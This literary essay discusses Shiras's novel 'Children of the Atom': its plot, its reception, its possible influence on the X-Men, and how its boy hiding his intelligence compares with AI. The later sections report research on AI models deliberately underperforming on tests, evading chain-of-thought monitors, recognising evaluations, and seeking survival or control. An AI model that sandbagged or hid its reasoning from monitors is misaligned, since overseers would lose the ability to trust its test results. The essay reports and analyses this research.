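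Fred gives himself away while describing an early test he wants to develop for the sex of an unborn calf, so that a farmer who wants a heifer can abort a bull. He remarks that it would work for human babies too. Tim jumps up and accuses him of all the tricks. Tim says that only someone who had pushed his feelings completely out of sight could think of such a plan or find such tricks funny. This is very weak detective work, since a cold-blooded idea about cattle doesn't prove that Fred touched the incubator, and Tim admits that he had earlier suspected Max, Elsie and Stella on psychological grounds too. But Tim is right, and Fred, who had expected to be caught "by Sherlock Holmes methods", stops denying it.

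The children vote to let Fred stay if he will study psychology with Welles. They promise not to tell the adults, but the adults hear it all on the recording. Mr. Curtis thinks Fred may be dangerous and wonders about sending him away. Welles says he would sooner send the others away and keep Fred, who needs the school most. Foxwell adds that if Fred is dangerous, they have no right to turn him loose on the world. Welles is appalled that Tim humiliated Fred, a proud boy, in front of everybody, and he warns that he can do nothing if Fred is determined to resist him.

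In the last part, "Children of the Atom", Fred complains that a month of talks and reading hasn't helped him and asks the other children for practical exercises. Tim spits an apple seed into his hand and tells Fred to look at it until he understands how long it will take to become a tree. Fred is furious, but he has given his word, so he stares at it for an hour and finally sees the joke. When the exercises become a craze, Foxwell wonders whether the adults should stop this amateur therapy, and Welles says they might as well try to stop an avalanche.

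The hardest exercise is caring for an unwanted puppy from the pound. The others have agreed not to feed or pat her, so Fred has to do everything, and he takes her to bed because she cries at night. When Jay eventually points out that he could take her back, Fred says the pound would kill her, and "she needs me, and trusts me, and so I've got to keep her". Fred knew from the beginning that puppies need food and warmth, but now he thinks it is up to him to provide them. Welles imagined the same relationship at the end of the first story, but this time we see it from the master's side.

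Still, Fred is an easier test than he first appears, because he keeps his promises, is curious about what he lacks, and wants to stay. Gerrold says he had expected at least one real problem child, perhaps a master criminal or a boy who thought himself the natural ruler of the world. Welles replies that thirty children are unlikely to include one who is really insane. He may be right, but a child can lust for power without being insane, and Shiras never shows what the school would do with such a child who refused the puppy.

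### Tommy Mundy and the crowd

In "Children of the Atom", a television preacher exposes the children, who find out by watching his programme, although the SF Encyclopedia describes the ending as the children revealing themselves. One evening early in 1974, Elsie's aunt, the school cook, asks to watch the preacher, Tommy Mundy, on the set in the hall. Mundy once studied for the priesthood and now preaches without any church's authority. He announces that inhuman monsters, born of the atomic explosion, have gathered behind a fence in the hills outside Oakland, where they are building secret weapons and spreading propaganda under false names. He says that God did not create them and that even Satan is more lovable. He tells his audience to pray, and finishes with "Thou shalt not suffer a witch to live!"

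Shiras never explains how Mundy found out. Much of what he says is nonsense, but the children really are mutants who publish under false names and have been deceiving visitors.

An angry crowd soon gathers at the locked gate. People throw stones, break a window and cut the telephone wires. Gerrold wants to electrify the fence, but Miss Page stops him because one shock would convince everybody that the school had ray guns. Robin, a boy who collects snakes, creeps close enough to hear that the crowd expected Mundy to come and lead them, but he hasn't come. Tim walks into the floodlights empty-handed and asks what they want. Greg, a boy from his old school and Scout troop, calls out, "That's only Timothy Paul!" Miss Page comes forward next, and people recognize her too. Welles follows, introduces everyone else by name and invites the crowd to come back in daylight. A sheriff's deputy suggests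 that they go home, and they do, without anyone having been hurt.

Greg is telling the truth as he knows it, but he remembers the boy Tim spent years pretending to be. Tim doesn't correct him. When Greg asks where the monsters are, Tim says he doesn't know any, and he tells the crowd nothing about his intelligence or his parents.

Over the next few days the school answers Mundy more openly, though it keeps some of the pen names secret. Clergy of several faiths defend the children, and Fred publishes an analysis of the speech under his most respected pen name. Mundy then says he was misinformed. He had understood that the children had no human parents, and he says he would have been justified if that were true.

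### Going back to school

Once things are calm, Tim tells the children that he is returning to his old school the next day. He wants the others to spread out among the city's public and parochial schools, one or two to each. He says Mundy's lies will last because argument can't remove all suspicion. The children were safe at the gate because people in the crowd knew him, not because of his speech, and nobody will know any of them if they stay behind a fence. He now says that "intelligence is not enough. It isn't even the most important thing," though at the start of the school year he had expected intelligence to do nearly everything.

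Under Tim's proposal, the children would still live together at the school and work on their own projects. He has counted 178 school days in the previous year, at about five hours each, or roughly a tenth of the hours in a year. Elsie protests, but Max and Rose are persuaded, and Fred says, "Let's join the human race." (Laskowski gives the line to Tim, but it means more coming from Fred.) Stella objects that they have always been human, and Fred answers that some of them had thought of seceding. Nobody has asked the adults, though one child predicts that Welles will never allow it. The book ends there, with the adults no longer in charge even in pretence.

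Zweig, in *Belated Reviews PS#1*, thinks that Shiras "wimps out" by deciding that the way to deal with ordinary people is to be ordinary. That is a little harsh, since the children keep their laboratory and their plan to connect all knowledge. But Tim says that they did better in hiding than in their ivory tower, and he is sending them back to the classrooms where most of them learned to hide. Their neighbours now know roughly what they are, which should make some difference. Tim wants the children to show other people friendship and "right feeling", but he doesn't say whether he will keep getting Bs to hide his ability.

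## Readers since 1953 and the comparison with AI

### Reviews and reputation

The first reviewers mostly liked the book for being quiet. Nancy Nye, in an *Oakland Tribune* review that Gnome Press quotes, called it "another step in science fiction's coming-of-age" and praised its restraint. The *Tribune* was Shiras's hometown paper and printed a long article about her beside the review, so Nye may have been inclined to be kind. Groff Conklin, who had no such reason, recommended the novel without reservation in the magazine *Galaxy*, saying its characters lifted it above the usual story about a supergenius.

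Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, who edited *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, admired the original stories but were disappointed by the novel, which they found talky and short of suspense. P. Schuyler Miller, writing in *Astounding*, also preferred the original stories, though he thought the book a fair example of what science fiction does well.

Later readers have continued to prefer the first story, "In Hiding". The Science Fiction Writers of America included it in its Science Fiction Hall of Fame as one of the best longer stories from before 1965. In 2018 Lisa Yaszek reprinted it in *The Future Is Female!*, a Library of America anthology. The review site Telltale Books compares it with "Flowers for Algernon", Daniel Keyes's story about an operation that temporarily raises a man's intelligence, and finds it less powerful but concerned with the same loneliness.

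According to the Gnome Press history, fans took the novel to heart more than any other story since *Slan*, because they too felt like bright children whose parents did not understand them. It probably helped that Tim lives much as many fans did. He reads everything, has few friends nearby, writes to strangers, and finds others of his kind through an advertisement.

### Kind adults and a born elite

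According to Science Fiction Ruminations, the sympathetic adults rescue the stories, but its ratings still fall from 3.75 out of 5 for "In Hiding" to 3.25 and then 3 for the two sequels. By "New Foundations", the lack of real challenges had begun to grate on the reviewer. PopMatters' *X-Men ex nihilo?*, an essay on the ancestors of Marvel's mutants, makes a similar complaint about the whole novel, saying it has very little conflict and a lot of mid-century psychology.

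The book's kindness and its lack of conflict are linked, because Shiras gives her hidden children adults who deserve their trust. After "In Hiding", the only suspense is how long each child will take to realize this. Tim takes months, but most of the others want Welles to find them.

Other readers object to the children's superiority itself. The critic Roz Kaveney suggested the term "pariah elite" for *The Encyclopedia of Fantasy*. The definition there, quoted in Karavansara's *Pariah Elite*, describes a despised group that preserves secret knowledge the world needs. In science fiction, the term applies more loosely to almost any gifted minority that other people fear. SF Encyclopedia's *Pariah Elite* separates such groups from "secret masters", who influence a world that doesn't know they exist.

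For most of the novel the Wonder Children are closer to secret masters, though very mild ones, than to a pariah elite. Beth and Jay reach a wide public under false names, and nobody can despise the children as a group until Tommy Mundy tells the public about them. The children fear becoming a pariah elite, and Tim sends them back to ordinary schools partly to prevent that.

A commenter on the Science Fiction Ruminations review thinks people dislike such characters because they owe their achievements to radiation or hidden ancestry instead of hard work, which to the commenter smacks of eugenics. This is a fair complaint about Shiras. Her children work very hard, but an ordinary child could never catch up with them through hard work. A lonely reader who identifies with Tim may also enjoy the idea that loneliness is a sign of superiority.

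SF Encyclopedia credits Shiras with avoiding most of the clichés about persecuted children who are destined to rule the world. Welles does imagine Tim's kind controlling the world at the end of "In Hiding". But the later parts of the book, which readers like least, are also the least flattering to the children. In them, Welles worries about the same idea, and Tim finally decides that intelligence isn't the most important thing.

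### The X-Men

Stan Lee and Jack Kirby created the X-Men for Marvel Comics in 1963. Their heroes are teenage mutants at a private school run by Professor Charles Xavier, who protects them from a world that fears them. Lampkin (2016), in *Meet the original ‘X-Men,’ part 2*, points out that Welles's school has the same purpose. In the first issue Xavier also mentions that his parents worked on the first atomic bomb project, a detail very like Shiras's story. But Xavier, unlike Welles, is a mutant and can read minds. Welles's pupils write sonnets about Aquinas, while Xavier trains his uniformed pupils to fight other mutants.

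Two other similarities are striking but came too late to show what Lee and Kirby had read. PopMatters compares Tommy Mundy with William Stryker, an evangelist who preaches against mutants in *God Loves, Man Kills*, but Chris Claremont wrote that graphic novel in 1982. Marvel published a six-issue series called *X-Men: Children of the Atom* in 1999, and it could have taken the phrase from Shiras's title even if her book had no influence on the creation of the X-Men in 1963.

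Many people believe that *Children of the Atom* inspired *X-Men*. An online exhibit from the University of New Brunswick's library describes the novel as "generally thought to be inspiration" for the comic. PopMatters says that *Children of the Atom*, *Odd John*, *Slan* and the Baldy stories clearly influenced Lee and Kirby, but admits it doesn't know whether either man had read any of them. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on *X-Men* doesn't mention Shiras. When the Science Fiction Ruminations reviewer asked whether there was direct evidence, a commenter who had made the comparison knew of none.

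A commenter at Comics Beat adds that Lee always described mutation as an easy way to explain the characters' powers, and that Kirby was more likely to have known the pulp magazines. Shiras may also have influenced Marvel indirectly. Some people trace Marvel's radiation heroes to a 1953 article about mutants by Otto Binder in the magazine *Mechanix Illustrated*, and Bleeding Cool's *Comics' First Mutant Children of the Atom?* says Binder probably got the idea from Shiras's novel. Some influence is therefore plausible, but *Odd John* already had a colony of young mutants and *Slan* already had frightened humans turning against mutants, so Lee and Kirby could have found most of what they needed without Shiras.

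### Tim's score and sandbagging by AI models

Writers on artificial intelligence do not seem to cite Shiras, and there is no sign that her book influenced their work, though the two can be compared. The closest parallel is Tim's IQ score of about 120. He could have scored far higher, but he chose a result that matched what people already believed about him.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI whose goals conflicted with its makers' might cooperate while it was weak, and might deliberately fail some of the harder tests, until it was strong enough not to need their approval. Tim also plans to stay in disguise only until he grows up, but he hides because he is afraid of people, and he has no plan to do anything to them.

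In 2014 Bostrom had to argue from what a clever system would have reason to do. Researchers have since found that AI models can sandbag when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' ordinary scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then asked the models to score at a chosen level. Models that were good at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging. Tim does something very similar, because he too aims at a particular score.

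*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests a way of catching sandbagging that comes from clinical psychology, where testers sometimes suspect a patient of faking an impairment. On a test of fifty questions with two options each, someone who knows nothing and guesses will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A patient who scores 15 therefore almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

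In the experiment, researchers told small language models to underperform and looked for scores below chance, which would have shown the models avoiding the right answers, but they did not find this pattern. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, instead favoured certain positions in the list of options. The 2026 follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, reports that it chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. That is about 58% of its answers, compared with at most a third if it had spread them evenly over six or more options.

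A teacher who saw those answers would know something was wrong. They are a little like Tim's first answers to the inkblots, which only made Welles more suspicious. Tim does much better on an intelligence test, where he gets enough questions right that a check for scores below chance would not catch him. A small model's clumsiness is also weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

A model that underperforms when told to has shown that it can, but not that it would do so unasked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments closer to Tim's motive, in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal, though it was deceptive less often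 than the company's earlier model o3. The goals that the testers put in its instructions made a large difference. Unlike Tim, who developed his fear over years, these models read about the threat at the start of the test.

### What the companies reported in late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out in September with the model GPT-6 Astra. It reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put anything incriminating there. The company also found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks.

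Anyone who read Tim's private newspaper would have quickly learned his secret, and AI developers hope that reading a model's chain of thought will be similarly revealing. But Tim would have revealed less in the newspaper if he had known that Welles was reading it.

A test that finds no sandbagging is reassuring only if it would have detected sandbagging had there been any, and Gross's study had the same difficulty. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic has also become less certain. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals that a model's makers did not intend, from very low to low. It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests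 as the reason.

Models are also becoming harder to test without their recognising the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from inside the model indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are not rates of sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test might equally well behave better than usual. cheema complains that Anthropic makes little attempt to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

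Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research had the same trouble with Astra, which made the firm's tests much less useful. None of this proves the models are dangerous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the companies, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low. But the companies are in something like Welles's position after the first interview, when all of Tim's answers were suitable and Welles couldn't tell what they were worth.

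### Mothers, babies and puppies

If people can't rely on tests, they will want a greater intelligence that means them well. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, proposed something like this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Rogelberg reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people can deal with this by dominating it. He says developers should instead give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one.

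According to Entrepreneur, Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically, but he has kept arguing for it. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports him asking for AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

Shiras's adults bring up children who are cleverer than they are and hope that treating them well will make them turn out well, whereas Hinton leaves out the childhood and makes the greater mind the parent from the start. The loyal dog at the end of "In Hiding" and Fred's puppy are closer to Hinton's idea.

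At first Fred looks after the puppy only because he promised to, but once he cares about her he no longer wants to give her up. Hinton reasons in much the same way when he predicts that most caring AI mothers won't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they won't want people to die.

This argument is reasonable, since anyone who cares about a creature has a reason not to become someone who doesn't. But it protects only care that already exists, and doesn't help anyone create that care or check that it is there. Hinton also says "most", and one powerful exception might do enormous harm.

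Care doesn't determine who makes the decisions, either. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives, and Fred's puppy has no say in anything. Babies grow up and start to argue, but people might remain the babies in Hinton's arrangement for good. Shiras's adults begin with far more authority than a baby has, but they lose most of it by the end of the book.

### Where the likeness fails

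Most of the differences between the Wonder Children and AI make the children easier to live with. They have human bodies, so they need food and sleep and can be in only one place at a time. Tim is no stronger than other boys, and the crowd at the gate could have killed him. He also has ordinary feelings and an ordinary upbringing. He loves his grandparents, he is lonely, and lying bothers him. A language model can write convincingly about such feelings, but its developers can't assume that it has them.

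There are also only about thirty children, all born after one accident, whereas a company can run many copies of an AI model at once. A hidden fault in the model will be in every copy. The children are all different, so when Fred starts playing cruel tricks, the others are upset and stop him. They also grow up at the usual speed. Tim is fourteen when the school opens, while Anthropic published its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 two months apart, in September and November.

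Developers have some advantages over Welles. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change what they tell it about the consequences, and compare the answers. Welles gets only one first interview with Tim, who remembers everything that happens in it. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Welles could have tried pentothal, but he would have lost Tim's trust.

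### Can a story be evidence?

The children in Shiras's book include one cold-hearted prankster and no tyrant because she wrote them that way, so the book isn't evidence of how often great intelligence goes with goodness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase "generalizing from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating a story as evidence about the real world. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003, and the full argument is in his 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

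Yudkowsky was tired of people who heard about advanced AI and at once brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with details, most of them unsupported. Readers treat the result as something that happened on another planet and might happen here, even if they don't exactly believe it. Yudkowsky once did this too, when he indignantly defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying the character was "crippled", before remembering that the character was fictional.

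Yudkowsky objects to using a story even as a starting point, when nobody claims it is true. He argues that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, the hard part is finding the few that deserve attention, and a person who begins with *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

This is a strong objection to predicting the future from a novel, but a weaker one to using a novel to find a question and answering it with other evidence. "In Hiding" isn't evidence of how many children conceal their intelligence, or of whether an AI would. But the story makes it easy to see that a test score is only a lower limit when the person taking the test has a reason to hold back, which is true even though Tim is fictional. Finding out how often test-takers hold back requires work like Gross's interviews and the sandbagging experiments.

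Yudkowsky's point about starting places still applies to Shiras. Her story makes a reader wonder whether Tim is good and whether Welles can win his trust. Nobody in the book made the children or owns them, so the story gives a reader no reason to think about companies racing to build more Tims or about who would control the copies.
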